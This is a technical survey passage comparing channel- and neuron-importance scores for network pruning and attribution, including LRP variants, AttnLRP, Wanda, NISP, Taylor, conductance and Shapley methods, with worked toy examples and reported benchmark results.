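$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

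Each term in the Taylor expansion is the relevance of one input. The expansion needs a reference point, and a good one for a picture of a building would be the same picture with only the building blurred out. Finding such a point for a whole network requires a slow search that may fail. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a small expansion for each unit, where a reference point is easy to find.

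The reference for the four-unit layer's output has to be a set of activations that makes the output zero. The activations cannot be negative, because they come out of a ReLU. One way to find such a set is to shrink the activations that raise the output, all by the same factor, and leave the others alone. Multiplying the activations of B and C by 2/9 reduces them from 1.5 and 3 to 0.33 and 0.67, which makes the output $4 \times 0.33 + 0.67 - 2 = 0$. The change in each activation times its outgoing weight is 4.67 for B and 2.33 for C, which are the z-plus scores. D gets zero because its activation does not change. The basic rule corresponds to a reference with all four activations at zero, so it includes D's −2.

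If the activations could take any value, the nearest reference would give a third rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. On the four-unit layer, this rule would give A 0.38 even though A is inactive. Like a weight norm, it does not use the unit's own activation, although the relevance arriving from above still depends on the data.

Montavon and colleagues prove that z-plus scores are conservative and never negative for networks with a single hidden layer and no positive biases. For deeper networks, they have to assume that a unit's relevance depends on the activations below it roughly as a ReLU unit's output would. The derivation is therefore a good reason to try the z-plus rule, but it doesn't establish that the scores are correct for a network like VGG-16. Yeom and colleagues chose the rule partly because small changes in the input don't make the scores jump.

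### Reducing relevance to one number per channel

In a convolutional network, LRP computes a relevance for every position of every feature map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 maps of 14 by 14 positions when the input is a standard 224-by-224 image, which makes about 100,000 values. To get one score per channel, Hatefi and colleagues add up the values within each map and average over the $n$ reference samples:

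$$\bar{R}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{p} R_{k,p}(x_s),$$

where $p$ runs over the positions. In the dense layers of a transformer, $p$ runs over the tokens. For an attention head, the sum covers all pairs of tokens.

The choice of samples affects the ranking. On the input (2, 1), unit A is active and the output is 10.5. The basic rule gives these scores:

| Unit | Relevance on (1, 2) | Relevance on (2, 1) | Mean |
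|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | −2 | −2.5 | −2.25 |

Channel A would appear to contribute nothing if judged only on the first input, but would rank above C if judged only on the second.

The ranking also depends on whether it keeps the sign of the scores. If it does, D ranks last and is pruned first. This makes sense if the aim is to raise the output being explained, but D may be needed for something else, such as keeping the logit down on pictures of other classes. Ranking by absolute value prunes A first and D second, which suits the aim of disturbing the output as little as possible. Hatefi and colleagues tried both and reached their highest pruning rates by removing the channels with scores closest to zero. Z-plus scores are never negative when the logit is positive, so both rankings are the same, but the scores no longer show that D lowered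 the logit.

Taking the absolute value after averaging, rather than before, lets positive and negative relevance cancel. If a channel has a relevance of 3 on half of the samples and −3 on the other half, its mean is zero and it looks dispensable, even though it changes the output on every sample. Averaging the absolute values would give 3. The same cancellation can happen between positions within one feature map.

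### Why start from 1?

When LRP starts from the logit, samples with large logits count for more in the average. The input (2, 1) produces an output 1.5 times as large as (1, 2) does, so it has 1.5 times as much relevance to distribute. Yeom and colleagues instead start from 1 for every sample so that each reference sample has equal influence, including those the network classifies with low confidence. They do this because the samples used in pruning are often few and new to the network.

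When LRP starts from 1 instead of the logit, the scores become shares of the output. Under the basic rule, B's relevance is then 0.86 and 0.57 on the two inputs, instead of 6 on both. This works less well when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two channels contribute 6 and −5.9 to a logit of 0.1, their shares are 60 and −59, so that sample still dominates the average. Under the basic rule, a negative logit also reverses the sign of every share. Z-plus has neither problem when it starts from 1, because it divides only by the sum of the positive contributions.

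### Folding in batch normalisation

LRP can give different scores depending on how it handles batch normalisation. Yeom and colleagues remove the ambiguity by merging the normalisation into the filter before they compute any relevance. Once training is over, the normalisation uses a fixed mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, so the filter and the normalisation together compute

$$\gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x + b - \mu}{s} + \beta = \left(\frac{\gamma}{s}\,w\right)\cdot x + \left(\frac{\gamma\,(b-\mu)}{s} + \beta\right),$$

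where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned numbers of the normalisation, unrelated to those in the LRP rules. The right-hand side is an ordinary filter with new weights and a new bias. The network's predictions stay the same apart from rounding errors.

A negative $\gamma$ shows why this step is necessary. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −8 to a filter's sum, giving −3, and the normalisation multiplies this by −1. The channel outputs 3 because of the second input. If LRP treats the filter separately from the normalisation, z-plus counts only the positive contributions to the filter's sum and assigns all the relevance to the first input, which lowered the output. After folding, the contributions are −5 and 8, so the second input gets all the relevance.

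Folding also removes the arbitrary scale of the filters, because the division by $s$ cancels it.

### Where to read the score in a block with a skip connection

A residual block uses a skip connection to add its input to the output of its convolutions. LRP treats this addition like any other sum. If the convolutions supply 1, the skip connection supplies 4, and the sum has a relevance of 10, the convolutions get 2 and the skip connection gets 8.

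A filter at the end of the block can therefore score 2 on the convolutional path and 10 after the addition. The score of 2 is the right one for deleting the filter and leaving the skip connection in place. The score of 10 applies to deleting that whole dimension of the running total, which also removes what earlier blocks added to it.

The two readings can produce unrelated rankings. In *REACH*, Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026) studied a network that estimates how radio signals between vehicles are distorted, with five residual blocks of 256 filters each. They scored each filter by the size of its activation times its gradient, which for ReLU networks equals the basic rule apart from the sign. The rank correlation between the two readings over all 1,280 filters was −0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

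After the addition, each block had about a fifth of the total relevance, but on the convolutional path the second block had 29.9% and the last only 6.8%. The last block therefore mostly passed on what it received.

Ngorima and colleagues decided against the epsilon rule because the two paths can nearly cancel, and then $\varepsilon$ determines the scores instead of the network's computation. With the small $\varepsilon$ that Hatefi and colleagues use, this would happen only if the paths cancelled almost perfectly. It is more likely at larger values, such as 1.

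### Extending the rules to transformers

The rules need little change in a transformer's dense block. The epsilon rule passes relevance from the block's output back to each channel's activation $a_k$, and the nonlinear function passes it on unchanged, as a ReLU does. But relevance must pass through every later attention block and normalisation layer before it reaches a channel in an early block. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention and normalisation as the main reasons earlier methods gave unreliable explanations.

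Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector barely changes the result. A Taylor expansion around the actual input therefore assigns nearly all the relevance to the constant term and almost none to the vector. *XAI for Transformers* solves this problem by treating the divisor as a fixed number, so relevance passes straight through. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps this solution and shows that it also follows from deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference.

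Attention needs more work. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from the tokens it can see:

$$O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}\,V_{ip},$$

where $V_{ip}$ is entry $p$ of token $i$'s value and $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The scores themselves are products of two further vectors, the queries and the keys.

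Both factors in $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ depend on the input, and neither has a better claim to the product than the other. *AttnLRP* therefore divides the relevance of $O_{jp}$ among the terms of the sum and then splits each term's share equally between its two factors. The attention weight gets

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens with values 4 and 8. The output is $3 + 2 = 5$. If its relevance is also 5, the first weight and the first value get 1.5 each, and the second weight and the second value get 1 each.

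The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores $x_i$ that produced them:

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(A_i) - A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\Big).$$

The scores in this example could be 1.1 and 0, which give those weights. The first score gets a relevance of $1.1 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 2.5)$, or about −0.41. The negative sign makes sense because a higher first score would take attention away from the second token, which has the larger value. The second score gets a relevance of 0.

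The weights had a relevance of 2.5, but only −0.41 reaches the scores, and a hidden bias term absorbs the remaining 2.91. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax still spreads the attention evenly when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output is independent of the scores. They report that most earlier rules, which forced the relevance to add up, could become numerically unstable. Because the bias term absorbs relevance, layers before an attention block may have a smaller or larger total than layers after it, which weakens the case for comparing scores across layers without rescaling them.

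The simpler method in *XAI for Transformers* treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the example, the two values would get 3 and 2. This conserves total relevance, but a channel whose only effect is to change where later heads attend gets none.

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two methods by removing input tokens from a text in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the area between the two curves. A larger area means a better ranking. *AttnLRP* scored 10.93 and the simpler method 7.85 when LLaMa 2-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. This is good evidence about the scores for input tokens, but it doesn't directly test the scores for channels.

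The researchers also used the method to look for individual channels. When Phi-1.5, a small language model, continued a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic", channel 3948 in layer 17 was one of the most relevant. The texts that activated it most were about cold temperatures, and its outgoing weights favoured words related to cold places and winter sports. When the researchers switched this channel off and strongly amplified another one linked to sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Because they changed both channels at once, the result doesn't show what switching off channel 3948 alone would have done.

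Some implementations omit parts of the calculation that matter more for channels than for tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers did not pass relevance through the dense blocks, so they could not score the channels inside them. *Revisiting LRP* notes that existing methods also assign no relevance to the information transformers need about token order, which violates conservation. If a model adds this information only at the input, the omission does not affect channel scores, because the backward pass reaches the input after all the channels. But many language models add it in every attention block, where the omission could change the scores of channels earlier in the network.

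### What the calculation costs

For each reference sample, LRP scores every channel in every layer with one forward pass and one backward pass. Yeom and colleagues say this takes about as long as computing gradients. The backward pass needs the stored activations, which take up a lot of memory in a large model. Achtibat and colleagues note that one can store only some of them and recompute the rest, which requires a second forward pass.

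LRP takes far less computation than measuring removal damage directly. On a thousand prompts, it takes a thousand forward and a thousand backward passes, while testing every channel of a language model takes hundreds of millions of forward passes. The backward pass can also stop early if only one layer needs scores. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses LRP to score attention heads and ends the backward pass at the layer being scored.

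*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) scores individual weights as well as channels and heads from the same pair of passes. The reference samples are general text when the goal is to compress a model, and examples of a single task when the goal is to find the circuit behind that task.

LRP can be harder to program than to compute, because it needs a rule for every operation in the network. Yeom and colleagues had to rewrite the additions in ResNet's skip connections to attach their own backward rule. Two papers describe ways to reduce this work. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes epsilon-rule scores as the input times a modified gradient, so standard gradient software can do most of the calculation, and only the nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation need special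 treatment. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) goes backwards through the record of operations that such software already keeps, and processes each operation only after the relevance from all the later ones has arrived.

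## What do activation-based and gradient-based scores measure instead?

Many importance scores are easier to compute than LRP. Some use only the activations from a forward pass, and others use gradients, which training software already calculates. They differ mainly in whether they reflect a channel's input, what later layers do with its output, or both.

### Activations on their own

The simplest score of this kind is a channel's mean activation over $n$ reference samples and the $M$ positions of its feature map:

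$$\bar a_k = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{M} a_{k,p}(x_s).$$

In their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues give the reasoning behind mean activation: a channel detects a feature, so if its output is small, the feature is probably unimportant for the task. Mean activation reflects the incoming weights, the bias and the data, but not the outgoing weights. In the four-unit layer, the activations of units A to D on the input (1, 2) are 0, 1.5, 3 and 4. D therefore ranks first, although it lowers the output by 2, and B ranks third, although it contributes 6 to an output of 7. Over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), the means are 2, 1.5, 3 and 4.5, so an engineer using this score would delete B first.

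Molchanov and colleagues also test the standard deviation of the activation. This score is zero for a constant channel, even if its mean is high, so it suits an engineer who adjusts the next layer's biases after pruning.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, count how often a channel outputs exactly zero. Their score, the average percentage of zeros (APoZ), is

$$\text{APoZ}_k = \frac{1}{nM}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{p=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[a_{k,p}(x_s)=0\big],$$

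and they prune the channels where it is highest. On 50,000 ImageNet images, 631 channels of VGG-16 were zero more than 90% of the time. The average ranged from 31% in the second convolutional layer to 93% in the last.

Hu and colleagues deleted the channels whose APoZ was more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean, retrained the network, and repeated both steps. Over six rounds, the last convolutional layer shrank from 512 channels to 390 and the first dense layer from 4,096 to 1,513, while accuracy rose from 68.4% to 70.4%. The retraining probably explains the gain, since the first deletion lowered accuracy to 64.1% before the network was retrained.

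APoZ ignores how large the non-zero activations are. A channel that outputs 100 at 5% of positions has an APoZ of 95%, and one that outputs 0.01 everywhere has an APoZ of zero. A detector for a rare class will therefore look dispensable. Molchanov and colleagues add that APoZ is similar across the first layers whatever the task, because channels there learn the same kinds of edge detector. APoZ is also of little use in the many transformers with smooth activation functions, which almost never output exactly zero.

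Activation statistics did badly in a large language model. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the 10% of neurons with the lowest scores from LLaMA-7B, without retraining. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to about 100,000 when they ranked neurons by mean activation, to 161 with the standard deviation and to 16.4 with the mean square. The mean may do worst because a channel in this model can have large positive and negative activations that average out near zero.

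### Wanda: weights times the size of their inputs

Sun and colleagues' own method, Wanda, scores single weights. For the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix, the score is

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2,$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the root of the summed squares of input $j$ over all tokens in the calibration set. Deleting this weight changes the row's output on token $t$ by $W_{ij}x_{tj}$, so the score is exactly the size of that change over the whole set. It doesn't depend on what later layers do with the row's output.

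Wanda compares each weight only with the others in its row. At 50% sparsity, it sets the lower-scoring half of every row to zero. The table gives perplexity at this sparsity without retraining. Because Wanda removes no whole channels, these results test a way of judging individual weights rather than a ranking of channels. They show how much it can help to consider the inputs as well as weight size.

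| Model | Intact | Pruned by weight size | Pruned by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 10,000 or more | 11.42 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.59 | about 300,000 | 11.27 |

SparseGPT, an earlier method that also uses the correlations between inputs and adjusts the surviving weights, reached a perplexity of 7.22 on LLaMA-7B. Computing its scores took 203 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for Wanda. Wanda also needs little data, reaching a perplexity below 7.7 with a single calibration sequence.

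Sun and colleagues designed Wanda around outlier activations. In language models with more than about six billion parameters, a few dimensions of the residual stream hold values around 100 times larger than the rest, and the model is much worse at predicting text without them. Pruning by weight size can delete small weights that multiply these large values, even though those weights contribute a lot to a row's output.

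One of their experiments supports this explanation. When they compared only weights that multiply the same input, every weight in the group had the same input norm, so Wanda and weight size picked the same weights and both gave a perplexity of 8.86. Pruning by size across the whole layer gave 17.29. Removing differences in input size from the comparison therefore closes more than four fifths of the gap between weight size and Wanda.

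Ranking weights within each row instead of across the whole layer brought a smaller gain, lowering Wanda's perplexity from 7.95 to 7.26. In two image classifiers, ranking by row was slightly worse, but Wanda's scores still beat weight size, especially at 70% and 80% sparsity.

Because Wanda ranks weights within each row, its rankings also stay the same under rescaling, which changes a network's weights but not its function. On the input (1, 2), B's two weights score 0.5 and 1. If B's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten, the scores become 5 and 10, so their order within the row stays the same. In the next layer, B's activation is ten times as large and the weight on it is a tenth as large, so that weight's score doesn't change.

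Adding up Wanda's scores across each row to get a channel score removes the protection against rescaling. The sums are 7 for A, 1.5 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D, but rescaling raises B's sum to 15 and moves it from last place to first. Adding up the scores of each channel's outgoing weights instead gives 0, 6, 3 and 2, which are the sizes of the four contributions and don't change under rescaling.

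A 2026 successor gives some rows more weights than others. Mishra (2026), in *F-WANDA*, measures how sensitive the loss is to the output $y_i$ of each row:

$$\bar\omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial y_{t,i}}\right)^2,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $N$ the number of tokens. Multiplying a row's Wanda scores by $\sqrt{\bar\omega_i}$ would change nothing, because every weight in the row gets the same factor. Mishra therefore makes the number of weights that a row keeps proportional to $\sqrt{\bar\omega_i}$ and leaves the total for the layer fixed.

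On LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, F-WANDA lowered perplexity only from 6.92 to 6.85, but it raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 41.5% to 43.1%, compared with 45.3% for the intact model. The 13-billion-parameter model gained a similar 1.4 points, but each result comes from a single run. Mishra's perplexity for pruning by weight size, 14.89, matches Sun and colleagues' figure exactly, although the two papers give different perplexities for the intact model (5.47 and 5.12), so this baseline may not come from the same setup as Mishra's other results.

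Unlike Wanda, F-WANDA is also sensitive to how a row is scaled. If a row's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's weights shrink to compensate, the network computes the same function, but the gradient with respect to the row's output falls to a tenth and F-WANDA keeps fewer of the row's weights.

### NISP: outgoing weights without activations

Neuron Importance Score Propagation (NISP), by contrast, uses what comes after a channel and leaves out what goes into it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *NISP*, first score the units of the last hidden layer by how useful they are for telling the classes apart. They then pass these scores back through the absolute weights:

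$$s_k = \sum_i |w_{ik}|\,s_i,$$

where $i$ runs over the units that read channel $k$. Like LRP, this takes one backward pass, but the scores in a layer need not sum to any fixed total.

The rule comes from an upper bound on the effect of deleting a channel. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so deleting channel $k$ can change the important responses in the last hidden layer by at most $s_k|a_k|$, summed over the samples. Yu and colleagues then replace the summed activations with one constant large enough for every channel, which leaves only $s_k$ to rank by.

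In the four-unit layer, with an importance of 1 for the output, NISP scores the units 1, 4, 1 and 0.5. B rightly comes first, but A ties with C although A is inactive on (1, 2). Keeping the activations in the formula would give scores of 0, 6, 3 and 2. Dropping them also makes NISP sensitive to rescaling. When rescaling cuts B's outgoing weight from 4 to 0.4, B's score falls by the same amount, and B moves from first to last.

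Because NISP uses absolute weights, effects with opposite signs add up instead of cancelling. In the wheel network, $\max(0, A+B) - \max(0, A+B-1)$, channel A feeds one term that raises the output and one that lowers it, and NISP gives A a score of 2. For a picture with a wheel, a small change in A does not change the output.

Yu and colleagues cut the computation of ResNet-56 by 43.6% with almost no loss of accuracy, compared with 27.6% for Li and colleagues' pruning by L1 norm. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the network after pruning, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the ranking alone.

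### Activation times gradient

The gradient of the output with respect to a channel's activation measures how much the output changes when the activation changes slightly. In the four-unit layer, the gradients equal the outgoing weights, which are 1, 4, 1 and −0.5. Like NISP, the gradient alone doesn't account for how active the channel is. Multiplying each gradient by the unit's activation gives 0, 6, 3 and −2, which are the units' contributions to the output.

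The product estimates what happens when a channel goes to zero. If the loss $L$ kept changing at its current rate while the activation fell from $a_k$ to zero, the change would be

$$L(a_k = 0) - L(a_k) \approx -\,a_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}.$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, and Molchanov and colleagues named their pruning score after it. For a feature map, their 2016 version averages the product over positions, takes the absolute value and then averages over samples:

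$$T_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{p=1}^{M} a_{k,p}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{k,p}}\right|.$$

The absolute value is needed because training drives the average gradient towards zero, while the product can still be nonzero on individual samples. If the product follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, its average absolute value is about $0.8\sigma$. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, assumes that the first-order term is zero because the average gradient is close to zero after training, and uses second derivatives instead. In Molchanov and colleagues' implementation, its scores took 30 times as long to compute as the Taylor method's.

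Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, use the square instead of the absolute value, and they work from weights and their gradients. They define two versions for a filter with weights $w_s$ and gradients $g_s$:

$$\Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s (g_s w_s)^2.$$

The version that adds before squaring equals the squared gradient of the loss with respect to a "gate", a factor fixed at 1 that multiplies the channel's output. That gradient is the activation times the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, summed over positions.

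With batch normalisation, the position of the gate matters. Changing the scale of a filter before the normalisation has no effect on the loss, so the products $g_s w_s$ for a whole training batch add up to essentially zero for every filter. Molchanov and colleagues place the gate after the normalisation, where the score becomes

$$\left(\gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\gamma} + \beta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\beta}\right)^2,$$

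with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ the learned scale and shift. When they work from the filter weights directly, they use the sum of squares, which cannot cancel.

### Where LRP and the gradient agree

The scores 0, 6, 3 and −2 are also what LRP's basic rule gives, and this holds for deeper ReLU networks too. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, show why by following relevance through two layers. Suppose channel $i$ feeds units $j$, which feed the output $y$. Without $\varepsilon$, and with biases counted in each unit's sum, the relevance of channel $i$ is

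$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jy}}{y}\cdot y = a_i\sum_j w_{ij}w_{jy},$$

where $j$ runs over the active units. Each $a_j$ cancels, and so does $y$, because LRP starts with the output itself as the total relevance. The remaining sum is the gradient of the output with respect to $a_i$. An inactive unit passes nothing back in either method.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that the epsilon rule equals the activation times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope $f'(z)$ of each nonlinear function. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the epsilon rule in a ReLU network therefore becomes activation times the gradient of the logit, which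 any training software can compute without special rules.

The ratio $f(z)/z$ and the slope $f'(z)$ differ for other activation functions. LLaMA's dense blocks use $f(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=-2$, the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so the two methods send scores of opposite sign back through the same unit. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so its ratio is unbounded near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful results for it. The equivalence also doesn't cover the z-plus rule.

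### How the Taylor score differs from the epsilon rule

In a ReLU network, a comparison of the Taylor score with epsilon-rule LRP is really a comparison of the choices made around the same product. The Taylor score uses the gradient of the loss, while LRP usually starts from a logit. With the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the logit of class $c$ is the predicted probability $p_c$, minus 1 if $c$ is the correct class. The product for the loss is therefore

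$$a_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = \sum_c (p_c - t_c)\,R_k^{(c)},$$

where $R_k^{(c)}$ is the channel's relevance for that logit and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise.

A sample that the network classifies confidently therefore contributes very little to a loss-based score. Suppose the four-unit layer computes the logit of the correct class, and the only other class has a logit of 0. On (1, 2), the output is 7 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.91%, so the loss-based scores are the relevance scores multiplied by about −0.0009. On (2, 1), the output is 10.5 and the factor is 33 times smaller. Averaged over both inputs, the sizes of A's and D's relevance are nearly equal, at 2 and 2.25, but D's Taylor score is 17 times A's because A is active only on (2, 1).

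The factor also shows that a gradient describes the loss only near the current point. For B on (1, 2), the Taylor estimate of the rise in loss is 0.0055. Deleting B lowers the logit to 1 and raises the loss by 0.31, 57 times the estimate.

The 2016 Taylor score takes the absolute value before averaging over samples, so effects with opposite signs on different samples can't cancel. They can cancel in an LRP average that keeps the sign. Squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects. Suppose one channel has a product of 10 on 1% of samples and zero on the rest, while another always has 0.5. The first channel has a lower average absolute value (0.1 versus 0.5) but a higher average square (1 versus 0.25).

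Averaging gradients before squaring them can hide their size, because positive and negative values cancel. Molchanov and colleagues' 2019 procedure averages this way within each batch. Mishra tested the extreme case in F-WANDA by squaring the average gradient over the whole calibration set. The rows then received nearly equal budgets, and MMLU accuracy fell to 41.6%, about the same as plain Wanda's.

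The 2016 Taylor score divides each channel's score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer. This reduces the advantage that channels in narrow layers have under LRP. If all channels within a layer are equally relevant, a channel in a 64-channel layer scores 2.8 times as high as one in a 512-channel layer, compared with eight times under LRP. Normalising also makes a layer that hardly affects the loss look as important as the others. Molchanov and colleagues dropped this step in 2019 because it fails in networks with skip connections.

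LRP users can make similar choices. Aketi and Raghunathan set the starting relevance to 1 at the correct class, average relevance over each feature map, and normalise it within each layer and class. They then give more weight to classes where the network is less accurate.

### Averaging gradients along a path

A channel can have a zero gradient even though it produced the output. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a channel $y=2x$ whose effect on the output stops growing at 1. When $x=1$, the channel outputs 2 and the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero.

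Their remedy builds on integrated gradients, a method for scoring the inputs to a network. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Conductance is the part of this attribution that passes through a given channel. Dhamdhere and colleagues define it as a sum over all the inputs, but *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that it equals the same kind of integral taken at the channel:

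$$\text{Cond}_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{d a_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the channel's conductance is 1 because its output affects the network's output during the first half of the path. The conductances in any layer add up to the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on the baseline.

In the wheel network, LRP's basic rule assigns zero to both A and B, but the conductance of each is 0.5. This is because, as A and B grow together from 0 to 1, the output rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays level. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. It also gives each channel 0.5, with only one backward pass. In the four-unit layer, conductance from a baseline of (0, 0) is again 0, 6, 3 and −2, because no unit switches on or off along the path.

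Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance by using it to choose filters for small classifiers. They picked four groups of five ImageNet classes, ranked an Inception network's filters for each group and trained a classifier on the top-ranked filters. With five filters, average accuracy was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for activation times gradient and 46.5% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over activation times gradient shrank to 3.4 points (87.8% to 84.4%). This is evidence that the filters carry information about a class, but not that the network needs them.

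Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022), in *SInGE*, follow a path better suited to pruning. They shrink one channel's incoming weights towards zero in small steps, leave the other channels alone, and add up the weight norm times the gradient norm:

$$I_k = \sum_{s=0}^{S}\|\mu^s w_k\|\,\big\|\nabla_{\mu^s w_k}F\big\|,$$

where $\mu$ is slightly below 1. They found that some gradients that are small at first grow sharply as the weights shrink, which a single gradient misses.

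If SInGE kept the signs and used very small steps, its sum would approach the exact change in output from removing the channel, which a single forward pass can measure. Because it uses norms, SInGE adds up the size of every change along the way, including changes that later cancel. Its path also gives a different score from conductance. In the wheel network, shrinking A while B stays at 1 never changes the output, so A scores zero.

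Yvinec and colleagues compared several scores on ResNet-56, trained on the small images of CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy without fine-tuning. The intact network reached 93.5%, and guessing would give 10%.

| Score | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 42.0% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Gradient norm | 77.7% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Weight norm × gradient norm | 92.4% | 90.3% | 10.0% |
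| SInGE | 93.2% | 92.8% | 85.4% |

Most of the improvement at 75% and 85% comes from multiplying weight size by gradient size. Following the path matters most at 90%, where many weights must be removed and the initial gradients are presumably a poor guide.

### Averaging over every combination of channels

Conductance handles A and B well because they grow together, but it considers only one path. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, take every possible combination of channels into account. Their score comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If $V(S)$ is the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ are working, the score of channel $k$ is

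$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{k\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ channels. This is the average gain from switching the channel on when all the channels come on one by one in random order. In the wheel network, A adds 1 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after, so its score is 0.5.

Ghorbani and Zou choose this formula because it is the only one with all the properties they want. Channels that never change the performance get zero, interchangeable channels get equal scores, scores for two performance measures can be added together, and the scores of all channels add up to the whole performance.

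Ghorbani and Zou switch a channel off by holding it at its mean output, so a channel with constant output scores zero. In the four-unit layer, unit B would score zero over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) because it outputs 1.5 on both.

The exact calculation tests every subset of channels, which takes too much computation for a network like Inception-v3, with 17,216 filters. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders and skip the parts of each order where too few channels are on for the network to work. They also stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses this kind of sampling for the same reason.

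Removing the ten filters with the highest scores cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. This shows that the method can find critical filters, but pruning requires ranking the lowest-scoring filters reliably, and the method deliberately takes fewer samples for those.

### Which scores survive rescaling?

Mean activation fails the rescaling test because it grows when a channel's incoming weights grow, while the gradient and NISP fail because they shrink when its outgoing weights shrink. Multiplying activation by gradient cancels the two errors. The table gives each score for the four units on (1, 2), taking the unit's output as the quantity to explain. It also shows whether B's score stays the same when its incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten.

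| Score | A, B, C, D | Uses the inputs? | Uses later layers? | Unchanged by rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 5, 1, 2, 3 | No | No | No |
| Mean activation | 0, 1.5, 3, 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Share of zeros (APoZ) | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | Only whether the unit is active | No | Yes |
| Wanda within a row | Ranks weights, not units | Yes | No | Order within the row, yes |
| Wanda summed per row | 7, 1.5, 3, 4 | Yes | No | No |
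| NISP | 1, 4, 1, 0.5 | Only to score the last hidden layer | Yes, absolute weights | No |
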